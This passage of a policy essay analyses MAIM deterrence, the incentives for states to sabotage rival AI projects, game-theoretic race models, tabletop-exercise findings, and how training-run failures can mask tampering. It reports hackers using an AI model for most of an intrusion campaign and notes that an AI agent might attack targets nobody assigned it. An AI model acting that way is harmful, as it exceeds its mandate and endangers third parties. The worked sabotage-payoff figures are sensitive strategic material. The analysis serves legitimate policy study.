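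They also think that nuclear weapons might be more useful in such a war. Research from the early 1980s suggested that NATO would have needed hundreds of battlefield nuclear weapons to stop a significant share of the Soviet Union's 20,000 tanks in Germany, and that using them would have killed perhaps a million people. In East Asia, a few weapons could change the course of a war by hitting an aircraft carrier or a remote port. If leaders believe this, the first nuclear explosion is no longer the top rung. The destruction of cities still is, but a government may go further up the ladder before it starts to fear that outcome.

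*Escalation at Sea* (2018), an article in the US Naval War College Review, is more reassuring. It argues that low-level instability is normal in maritime disputes, but that the sea's characteristics make sustained cycles of escalation unlikely. Both views treat the sea as a place where states can keep a fight limited. Hiim and Tunsjø add that leaders who know this have less reason to avoid the fight. Nobody has tested whether the limits would hold in a war between the United States and China. India and Pakistan also had confidence in limits, but in 2025 they went from strikes on suspected militant sites to strikes on air bases in four days.

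### Maiming attacks under a nuclear threat

The limits that Hiim and Tunsjø describe are geographic, and many of the largest American AI data centres are on the American mainland. A Chinese missile strike on one of them would cross the boundary that makes a war over Taiwan look containable. Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness in MAIM's threats is that the victim may be able to deter the maiming attack itself. They point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

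In reply to a related criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. But a state with a good justification for sabotage can still be afraid to attempt it, and another of their arguments suggests that it should be. To show that a vague red line can deter, they cite American generals who have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and they observe that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If that threat protects the grid, the United States could try to extend it to data centres.

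A top rung that holds would protect AI projects better against missiles than against tampering. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney ranks possible Chinese actions from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage up to missile strikes and nuclear explosions, and thinks the more severe ones are much less likely. The paradox predicts this pattern. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Such a war could also damage AI projects even if no one targeted them, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips.

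The taboo on bombing data centres may be weakening as well. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But those attacks took place in an open war, so they are little evidence of whether a government would start a war over a training run.

### Would a superintelligence undo the nuclear top rung?

Nuclear war can serve as the top rung only while each country could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reviews fears that AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that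 even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney also expects that an attempt to disable every enemy weapon would fail, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. But a government that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed may be quick to fire in a crisis.

This debate poses a problem for advocates of MAIM. If Fearon is right, a state with superintelligence still could not safely attack a nuclear rival, so the rival has less reason to take risks to stop it. If he is wrong, the rival has a strong motive for sabotage, but the nuclear balance that might have kept the sabotage small is about to disappear. The other motive Hendrycks and Khoja give, fear that nobody will be able to control the AI, avoids this problem because an uncontrolled system might threaten even a country whose submarines are perfectly safe. The case for a long period of contained sabotage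 is therefore stronger if it rests on fear of losing control than if it rests on fear of American or Chinese dominance.

### Retaliation after an attack on AI projects

The other candidate for a top rung is the loss of the AI projects. For this threat to deter as nuclear war does, a state must still be able to retaliate after a devastating attack on its project. Wildeford and Delaney think it is unclear whether it could. They may be too pessimistic. If an attack wrecked China's largest AI data centre, China would still have working missiles and intelligence services the next day, and could try to wreck an American data centre. The ability to retaliate is at risk mainly if AI comes to do most of the attacking and defending.

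The effect of retaliation is much less certain, because owners can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. David Abecassis makes the same case in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that developers who notice tampering can go back to an earlier version of the model, and that attacks on hardware would probably miss most of it. He writes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If so, sabotage would delay a project without stopping it.

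Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. This describes their proposal fairly, but it means that losing AI projects is not a top rung in Snyder's sense. The nuclear balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM a state gains a great deal if it disables its rival's project and its own survives.

### The cost of halting

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a simpler objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM. A state that gives in to the threat and halts its project loses the project, just as it would if it carried on and the attack succeeded. It may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

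Suppose a state would gain 100 units by finishing its AI project, spend another 5 by carrying on, and get nothing by halting. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, carrying on is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 5, which is better than halting unless *s* is above 95%, a success rate few saboteurs could promise. If *s* is 60%, the saboteur would have to add a punishment worth more than about 58 units, and the punishment would have to fall on something outside the AI project. Abecassis likewise concludes in MIRI's essay that a sufficiently strong threat would probably have to include attacks on non-AI assets or even general hostilities, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

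The objection is weaker if the rival demands less than a complete halt. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that states choose safer ones. A state that gives up the recursion keeps its data centres and can keep selling ordinary AI services. Suppose these are worth 40, and a maiming attack would destroy them along with the larger project. Carrying on then yields either 140 or nothing, minus a cost of 5, while giving up the recursion yields a certain 40. The state gives it up if *s* is above about 68%, a much lower threshold than the 95% for a complete halt.

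However, this help comes mainly from attacks that destroy buildings and chips. Covert tampering with one training run leaves the data centre standing, so a state that keeps training risks losing little more than one that halts. The nuclear threat does most to discourage the destructive attacks that would make halting worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to halt, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it hardened its data centres and dismissed negotiations, its rivals would have ample evidence of hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would keep pursuing dominance no matter how its rivals responded. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to delay a rival, but the saboteur would have to keep attacking for as long as the rival continued.

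Abecassis grants that cautious leaders might halt rather than gamble a huge investment on poor odds, even if the expected value favoured continuing. But a government that expects its rival to continue may see halting as surrender. In the example, halting would then have a large negative value, and the threat would have to be correspondingly more severe to make the government halt.

### Red lines and the speed of a recursion

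AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a racing state to use "salami slicing", advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which Abecassis calls about as late as anyone could possibly react. He notes that AI already speeds up human researchers and that the speed-up should grow smoothly, so there may be no clear day on which assistance becomes recursion. A model built for programming may also be good at AI research, and its developers can make it considerably more capable after training. The recursion might also go too fast for a rival to recognise it and respond.

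Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. If it were faster, they say, inspections could support an earlier line with a wider margin. Abecassis had already called this kind of argument circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but cannot tell when to carry out the threat without inspections. He prefers earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres.

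Hendrycks and Khoja also reply more generally that deterrence does not need precise lines. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" still influence behaviour, and states can clarify a vague threat by talking. Delaney notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if incursions always went unpunished.

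These examples show that a vague line can deter, though they involve conduct that is usually easier to observe than work inside an AI laboratory. They also concern only one of the two lines that MAIM needs. States must know roughly how far a rival may take its AI project and how far a rival may take its sabotage. Critics have written mostly about the line for AI projects, but the paradox depends more on the line for sabotage, because a saboteur can feel safe on the lower rungs only if it has some idea where they end.

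### Stakes that rise as a project nears completion

The damage that a nuclear war would do changes little from month to month, so the reasons for restraint stay much the same. With an AI project, a rival's reasons for restraint can change as the project advances. Early on, the project may be years from success and easy to overtake, but near the end a rival may believe that it has one last chance to act. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes the fear that the other side is on the verge of superintelligence as a possible motive for preventive war, which a state starts to stop a future shift in power.

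In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They judge that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely if a state tries to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if its rivals try to prevent one. This partly reverses MAIM, in which the state that has fallen behind attacks. It also means that completing a project would not end the danger, since the winner would then have a monopoly to protect.

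A RAND paper quoted in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. These are nearly the same beliefs that make MAIM's threats credible. Governments have little reason to sabotage a project unless they hold these beliefs, but if they hold them firmly, they may go further than sabotage. MAIM therefore works best when leaders are alarmed enough to threaten but not so alarmed that they attack early, and it is unclear what would keep them in that range as a project nears completion.

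Hendrycks and Khoja agree that sudden breakthroughs and poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken escalation. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce them. They are right that critics should compare MAIM with an unregulated race and not with peace. But the paradox needs a top rung that stays equally frightening throughout. Whatever its cause, this danger grows as the project advances, so it does not provide one.

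### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

Many people expect that if AGI could cause a great enough disaster, fear alone would slow the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a simple model to argue the opposite. Two states are racing. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost *I* and has a probability π of getting a safe system worth *V*. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. In the simplest version, the second state gets no share of the prize. The first state then expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, while the second expects −(1 − π)*D*, because the catastrophe would reach it too. *D* reduces both payoffs equally, so it drops out of the comparison, and going first is better whenever

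*V* > *I*/π

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, and a state that waits survives. Striking first is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

Suppose *I* is 10 and π is 50%. The prize for a nuclear first strike must then be worth more than 120 if *D* is 100, and more than 1,020 if *D* is 1,000. The threshold for deploying AGI is 20 in both cases. If AGI is worth 60 and *D* is 100, the state that deploys expects to lose 30, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose 50 if its rival goes first. Tan calls the range of values in which states behave this way the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 120 when *D* is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when *D* is 1,000.

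Fear can even speed up the race. If a state thinks it has a 50% chance of building a safe system and its rival only 45%, a *D* of 100 lowers the state's threshold from 20 to 10, because everyone is in slightly less danger if it goes first than if its rival does. A *D* of 200 lowers it to zero.

The contrast depends on Tan's assumption that a state that waits in the AGI race only leaves the decision to its rival, whereas a nuclear power that waits keeps the peace. If a state could trust its rival to wait too, both would expect a payoff of zero, and the threshold for AGI would be the same as for a nuclear strike. Tan acknowledges earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable if the risk of misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of going first. He argues that their result applies before the race begins and his applies once it is under way. In the RAND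 paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation, even though his basic one-round game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage. So fear of a shared disaster can restrain rivals, provided each believes that its own restraint will make the disaster less likely.

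States in Tan's model can deploy or wait, but they cannot sabotage each other. Adding that option to the example changes the effect of *D*. Suppose that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the rival, brings an expected loss of 10 from retaliation, and leaves both states without AGI if it works. AGI is again worth 60. When *D* is 100, a state expects to lose 35 by sabotaging and 30 by deploying, so it deploys. When *D* is 1,000, it expects to lose 260 by sabotaging and 480 by deploying, so it sabotages. A worse catastrophe therefore gives a state in this example a reason to attack, whereas in the nuclear case a worse top rung, with *p* unchanged, discouraged every act that might lead to it.

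### Sabotage as the means of enforcement

Nuclear deterrence did not depend on the proxy wars and border clashes that took place under it. American submarines would have deterred an attack on New York just as well if no Soviet adviser had ever gone to Africa. MAIM, by contrast, depends on sabotage, or at least on the belief that it will come. In principle that belief could be enough, and a perfectly successful regime would involve no actual sabotage. But governments do not know how well their methods would work against a rival's AI project. Abecassis notes that a state may have to try the lower rungs to learn whether it needs the higher ones. Its rival has similar doubts and may not take the threat seriously until it has suffered some damage.

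An essay posted online in March 2025 argued against MAIM on the grounds that it would probably "break" the stability–instability paradox. This wording is confusing, because the paradox is a claim about what happens under a stable balance, and a state cannot break it by behaving badly. If the essay means that AI projects offer no equivalent of assured nuclear retaliation, it is right, but then AI projects alone do not provide the stable balance that the paradox needs to explain conflict on the lower rungs. The essay's attempted proof that states will race regardless also assumes too much, because it allows the winner a potentially infinite payoff, which would outweigh any finite penalty. The essay is more persuasive when it observes that superintelligence might turn out very well, whereas nobody hopes to benefit from a nuclear exchange.

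The paradox is more useful if nuclear war remains the top rung and sabotage of AI projects happens beneath it. The nuclear balance then makes minor sabotage fairly safe, and the AI race supplies the gain, *g*, that seems to have been missing on the border between China and India. Together they would encourage sabotage even if AI projects had no top rung of their own. This would last only while both countries trusted their second strike and the sabotage stayed well short of anything they would treat as an act of war.

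Delaney roughly estimates how such a contest might go. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China does this much damage and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and they exclude lesser sabotage, which the paradox suggests would be the most common kind.

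Abecassis has seen something like that lesser sabotage in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis between governments. The players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He cautions that the sample is small, and players lose nothing if a crisis goes wrong.

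## The incentive to keep sabotaging a rival's AI project

The players in Abecassis's exercises slowed each other's AI projects without stopping them. A real government might consider that a failure, since it would have paid for the attacks and its rival would still be working on the project. It might instead decide that a few weeks' delay is worth having, that its rival probably won't retaliate, and that it can attack again next quarter.

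### Why small attacks can pay better than large ones

When the rule for a challenger is applied to covert sabotage, the gain is delay. Let *d* be the number of weeks the rival loses if the attack works, *s* the chance that it works, *v* the value of each lost week to the attacker, and *a* the cost of mounting the attack. As before, *r* is the chance that the victim responds, *k* the cost of that response, *q* the chance that the response leads on to the top rung, and *L* the loss there. To respond, the victim must now also notice the attack and form a view about who did it. The attack pays if

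*sdv* > *a* + *r*(*k* + *qL*)

The table compares two attacks using invented figures. Each week of delay is worth 1 unit to the attacker, and the loss at the top rung is 10,000 units.

| | Covert tampering | Destroying a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the attack works | 3 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Chance that it works | 60% | 60% |
| Cost of mounting it | 0.3 | 2 |
| Chance that the victim responds | 10% | 90% |
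| Cost of the response | 5 | 20 |
| Chance that the response leads to the top rung | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected gain | 1.8 | 24 |
| Expected cost | 0.9 | 110 |

Only the tampering is worth its expected cost. Thirteen rounds of it would cause an average delay of 23.4 weeks, about as much as destroying the data centre would, at an expected cost of 11.7 instead of 110.

This result depends on the risk growing faster than the delay as attacks get larger. If an attack that caused ten times the delay were only ten times as risky, a saboteur would gain nothing by dividing it into smaller ones. There are good reasons to expect the risk to grow faster. A failed training run is easier to mistake for a software fault than a burning data centre is, and a government would struggle to justify going to war over a three-week delay at a private company.

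Doubt about who was responsible also helps the saboteur. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution was a key need in shaping the international response. Officials who are unsure whom to blame will struggle to get allies to join sanctions, let alone anything stronger.

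Small delays are worth more if AI progress is gradual, so gradual progress may make petty sabotage more attractive even if it also makes war less likely. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand incremental steps, unevenly across different fields, and argues that this should reduce the temptation to attack because no single moment would decide the contest. That is a strong argument against a large preventive strike. But a saboteur does not have to find a decisive step, and delaying a rival by a few weeks helps about as much whenever it happens.

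Repeated attacks weaken some of the conditions that favour sabotage. If the victim has a 10% chance of catching the saboteur each time, the chance of catching it at least once in thirteen attacks is about 75%. Investigators also learn what to look for. In the example, tampering is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a response rises above 25%, or once the chance that a response leads to the top rung rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. A careful saboteur would pause after a near miss, but a careless one might take a dozen successful attacks without being caught as proof that the next is safe.

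The chance of successful sabotage depends on the target's security. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario called Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with it. They note that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and disrupt it. That range is narrow, and developers who know about the sabotage will try to raise their security above it.

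### What happens when both sides do it

Suppose two countries each have 104 weeks of work left, and each loses 3 weeks in every 13 to sabotage. Both then finish after about 135 weeks, which is 31 weeks late, and neither is ahead of the other. A third country with 120 weeks of work left, which would have finished last, finishes first if nobody attacks it.

If either country stops its sabotage alone, it will still lose 3 weeks a quarter to its rival's sabotage, while the rival finishes at week 104.

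The result changes if one country, the leader, has only 78 weeks of work left and the other, the follower, has 104.

| Weeks lost in every 13 | Leader finishes | Follower finishes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Week 78 | Week 104 | Leader ahead by 26 weeks |
| Leader 3, follower 0 | Week 101 | Week 104 | Leader ahead by 3 weeks |
| Leader 3, follower 3 | Week 101 | Week 135 | Leader ahead by 34 weeks |
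| Leader 5, follower 1 | Week 127 | Week 113 | Follower ahead by 14 weeks |

When only the follower attacks, it almost closes the gap. When the leader retaliates equally, the follower ends up further behind than if nobody had attacked, because it has more work left for sabotage to interrupt. A follower that expects equal retaliation therefore has little reason to start if it only cares about who finishes first. But delay could also give it time to steal the leader's work or to negotiate, and a government that fears losing control of AI may welcome a slowdown in both projects. Barnett and Scher list slower AI development among the advantages of their scenario, though they also rate its risk of war as high.

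Unequal exposure to sabotage matters more than the lead. If the leader loses 5 weeks a quarter and the follower only 1, a lead of half a year turns into a deficit of more than three months. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, the online essay that objected to MAIM, contrasts the symmetry of nuclear destruction with cyber capabilities, which vary greatly between countries. It is hard to predict which of two countries would suffer more. The one with more data centres has more to protect, but it can also move work to another site. Each government may believe it would come out ahead, and if both do, both have a reason to start the sabotage.

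### Root's model of mutual sabotage

Root treats the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. The one-round game that ends in mutual sabotage is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, but both would be better off if neither did. Mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth.

A forum essay called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this kind of game with nuclear arsenals. Building one uses up 1 unit, and a country that gets the weapons before its rival can take 2 units from it. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 overall and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything, so each loses 1. A country does better by building whether its rival refrains (1 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −2). Sabotage would have the same structure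 if an attack used up 1 of the attacker's units and an unanswered attack moved 2 units from the victim to the attacker.

Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the competition worse: "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repetition, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. The result for repetition is surprising because repetition is the standard way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Players who will meet again can threaten to punish selfish choices in later rounds.

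Suppose, using the arsenal numbers, that each country refrains from sabotage until it detects an attack and then sabotages in every later round. A country that attacks first gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later round, so restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If the victim takes three rounds to notice, the saboteur gains 1 in each of those rounds before the punishment begins, and restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 79%.

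The same approach suggests why Root's other two complications might do harm. If a wonder weapon raises the gain from an unanswered attack from 1 to 5, the required chance of continuation is 83% even when the victim notices immediately. A possible preemptive strike lowers the actual chance of continuation, because a country that expects to lose its project, or its ability to retaliate, has fewer future rounds to protect. A race to AGI also has something like a finish line, and a government that thinks it is close has little to fear from punishment next year, so restraint could break down when sabotage is most tempting.

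Root finds that shared dangers, including proliferation, may bring cooperation back, and the arsenal example also suggests when they could. Suppose each country's decision to sabotage also harms both countries by an amount *h*, perhaps because engineers under attack skip safety checks or because stolen tools reach criminals. If *h* is greater than 1, each country does better by refraining, whatever its rival does. But shared dangers have this effect only if sabotage increases them. If the danger is that a reckless rival will finish its project, sabotage reduces it, and greater fear gives a state more reason to attack, as it did when sabotage was added to Tan's model.

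The forum essay disputes the assumption that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Another RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race differently. Its two countries choose only between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and neither can sabotage the other. The paper assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, as the technology spreads to it.

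That second payoff affects how much a country gains from sabotage. If an attack raises a country's chance of finishing first by 10 percentage points, the attack is worth a tenth of the difference between *A* and *B*. If *A* is 100, the attack is worth 9 units when *B* is 10 but only 4 when *B* is 60. Countries that expect to share in a rival's success therefore have much less reason to sabotage it, and a government can influence that expectation by what it says it will do with AGI.

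Root also treats each country as a single player, but companies own most of the leading projects. An American company cannot retaliate against China for an attack, and it may prefer to hide the damage from customers and investors. The US government might then learn of the attack too late to punish anyone, which makes sabotage safer for the attacker. However, the attacking government has to choose among several companies, and slowing one may only help that company's domestic competitors.

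### What players do in simulated races

Unlike models, which assume that governments follow their payoffs, simulation games have people make the decisions. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play, two as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, every team invests in AI research and chooses up to two policy actions, some of them in secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, sometimes with dice.

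Early in the games, teams widely used cyber operations to steal intellectual property or sabotage research. States also used older methods, such as bribing employees of a rival's AI company. Most teams acted underhandedly in private while condemning the same behaviour in public. In quite a few games, the side that was behind in technology launched an attack near the end to stop the leader from developing the most advanced kind of AI.

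This sequence fits the account so far, since covert interference was common early and more forceful attacks came when one side was about to win. Military force rarely played a major role before the endgame. Players seemed to think that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force, much as did respondents in Kreps and Schneider's experiment. But less forceful attacks did not reliably contain the conflict. Hacking in the last turn could suddenly change who was ahead, which often destabilised the game. In a few games, teams used nuclear weapons.

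In a few games, players agreed to a treaty to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research resources defected. Defection was easier when the players had put less effort into verification. Agreements drafted hastily at the end of a game often broke down into cyber or military conflict within minutes. By then, players knew they would not have to live with the consequences, so the threat of future punishment no longer deterred them.

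The game's design may also have encouraged these results. A government team could win by accumulating cyber power, and success in a secret project often depended on hacking or on defending against it. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided how freeform actions turned out, and co-wrote the study. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and many worked on its risks. The sessions therefore show that informed people readily think of sabotage when the rules reward it, but they provide little evidence of how often a real government would approve it.

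Open measures such as export restrictions can also slow a rival, but they carry their own risks. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A country that controls chips can delay a rival by months without hacking anyone, but a rival that lacks such control may depend more on covert methods, so export restrictions could increase sabotage against the country that imposes them.

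### Reasons to leave a rival's project alone

Sabotage can destroy a government's best source of information about a rival's AI project. An intelligence service generally needs the same kind of access to tamper with a project as to watch it. If engineers trace a strange failure to an intruder, they will shut the intruder out. American military planners call this trade-off between disrupting a target and continuing to watch it "intelligence gain and loss."

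In the first example, covert tampering brought an expected gain of 1.8 and a loss of 0.9. If the access is worth 1 unit as a source of intelligence and the attack is certain to expose it, the loss rises to 1.9 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. If the attack has only an even chance of exposing the access, the loss is 1.4 and the attack is still worthwhile. A government that worries about a sudden breakthrough has the strongest motive for sabotage, but it should also value the access most, because after spoiling one training run it might be unable to see the next.

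Stealing a rival's model may also benefit a state more than sabotaging it. Theft was more prominent than sabotage in Intelligence Rising. The study's preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), lists the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all the games. A state whose own research is half a year behind, but which can copy its rival's results within four weeks, is never much more than four weeks behind. While the thefts continue, that state benefits from its rival's progress, and delaying the rival by three weeks would also delay the thief's next copy.

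This reason for restraint weakens as the leading project nears an intelligence recursion. A rival can tolerate being four weeks behind while models improve gradually, but the same gap could be disastrous if the recursion is about to begin. A government that steals a model also needs enough chips to run it. So a government might spy on a project for years and sabotage it only in the last months, when the access it has carefully protected is more useful for disrupting the project than for gathering intelligence.

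Economic ties give governments another reason to hold back. AI companies sell to customers and buy from suppliers in many countries, so damage to one of them may hurt the attacker's own economy. NotPetya also infected companies in Russia itself, including the oil producer Rosneft. The damage from corrupting a model that thousands of businesses use would be even harder to contain. But a failed experiment has few effects outside the laboratory, so these ties should discourage attacks on services more than tampering with research.

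A government must also believe that delaying its rival is worth something. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China seems to think about the race as MAIM would predict. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts say that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which applying and spreading AI matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, *v* is low for both countries, but it could rise quickly if either came to think that the other was about to pull away for good.

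### How AI changes the cost of hacking

AI models can now do much of the work of breaking into computer systems. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, but later models are more capable.

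Such tools lower *a*, the attacker's cost of mounting an attack, because a small team can try many more targets. They may also make access easier to replace. Suppose an attacker expects to lose access worth 1 unit but can quickly regain most of it with AI, so the loss is only 0.2. The expected cost of tampering falls from 1.9 to 1.1, and the attack is worthwhile again. The tools therefore weaken one of the main reasons for restraint. They could also make sabotage harder to limit, since more attempts mean more chances of discovery, and an AI agent may attack targets that nobody told it to attack.

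Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software before anyone exploits them. AI developers are well placed to do this because they can use their newest models before their rivals can. But a developer has to protect its suppliers, its employees' accounts and its data centres as well as its own code, while an intruder may need only one weakness. Installing repairs across all those systems can take longer than finding the flaws. The advantage probably shifts between attackers and defenders as new models appear. If an attacker expects defences to improve soon, it has a reason to act before they do.

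Leading in AI research does not guarantee leading in cyber operations. In the late stages of Intelligence Rising, one side surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power and could steal or disrupt AI systems it could not build itself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power, and they suggest this is because states can often build cyber power in secret but inevitably build military power in public. A government that cannot judge its rival's cyber skill cannot judge how exposed it is. In the weeks-lost example, exposure affected who came out ahead more than the lead did.

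### Known attacks on AI developers

Some of the best-known cases of foreign interest in AI companies involve theft or attempted theft. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group had emailed malware to OpenAI employees, but that its security systems had stopped the emails. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files on Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese technology companies.

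One confirmed case of deliberate interference with training came from inside a company. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. It said the incident had not affected its commercial models and online accounts of the damage were exaggerated. The case involved no foreign state, but it shows that one person with legitimate access can disrupt a project at a large, well-funded developer.

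Known cases are a poor guide to how much sabotage takes place. Theft may come to light when the stolen material turns up elsewhere or when investigators find copied files. The only sign of successful tampering may be a model that performs slightly worse than its developers hoped, which often happens for ordinary reasons. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about an attack, and governments may want to conceal what they know about the attacker. If most known cases are thefts, that could therefore mean that states prefer stealing or that stealing is easier to discover.

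## How noise and misattribution turn sabotage into a spiral

Sabotage can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault. Something goes wrong in a large training run almost every day, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for some of these faults. If it retaliates for a fault the rival didn't cause, the rival suffers an unprovoked attack and may retaliate in turn.

### Training runs fail without an enemy

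Developers train their largest models on thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) that work in step, so one failed chip can stop the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a model it trained on about 16,000 GPUs, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

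*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 155 failures during a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, or between one and two a day. That is well below Meta's rate, even allowing for the smaller number of chips. Yet *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on only 1,024 GPUs. Rates evidently vary a lot between data centres, so an investigator would struggle to say how many failures are normal.

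Most failures produce an error message that points to the faulty machine. But Wan and colleagues found that in more than 10% of incidents across ByteDance's platform, the job froze, slowed down or began producing meaningless numbers without a clear cause. The same symptom could have different causes. In one month, ByteDance traced 26 freezes in its largest jobs, 21 to infrastructure and 5 to its own engineers' code.

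The faults that most resemble subtle tampering are silent data corruptions, in which a chip computes a wrong answer and reports no error. Because the machines combine their results at every step, one wrong answer can spread to all of them, making its source hard to find. ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one such fault, and the chipmaker's diagnostic tool caught only about 70% of cases. In another incident, running that tool slowed the chips down, so diagnosing one problem can create another.

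Developers also have little commercial reason to investigate failures closely. ByteDance's system sometimes removes a group of about eight suspect machines, even though only one or two are likely to be faulty, and restarts the job without finding the exact cause. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in 54 days. Restarting quickly makes sense when thousands of expensive chips would otherwise sit idle, but it discards evidence that a counterintelligence officer would want. If an attack resembles a hardware fault, the software may just restart the job.

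### Why most alarms would be false

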